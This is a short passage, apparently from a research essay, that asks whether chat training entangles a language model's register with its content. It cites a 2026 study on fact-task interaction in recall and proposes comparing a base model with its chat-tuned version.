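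Chat training may change the answer. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) measured how far a model's success at recalling a fact depends on the combination of fact and task. This interaction accounted for about 10% of the variation at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and for 21% to 23% in versions trained further. Register could become more entangled with content in the same way, especially as chat training rewards particular tones. Running the same plain-text prompts through a base model and its chat-tuned version would test this. If only the base model has a shared register direction, the surface-filter view's geometry could be right about what a model learns from text but not about the chatbot people use.
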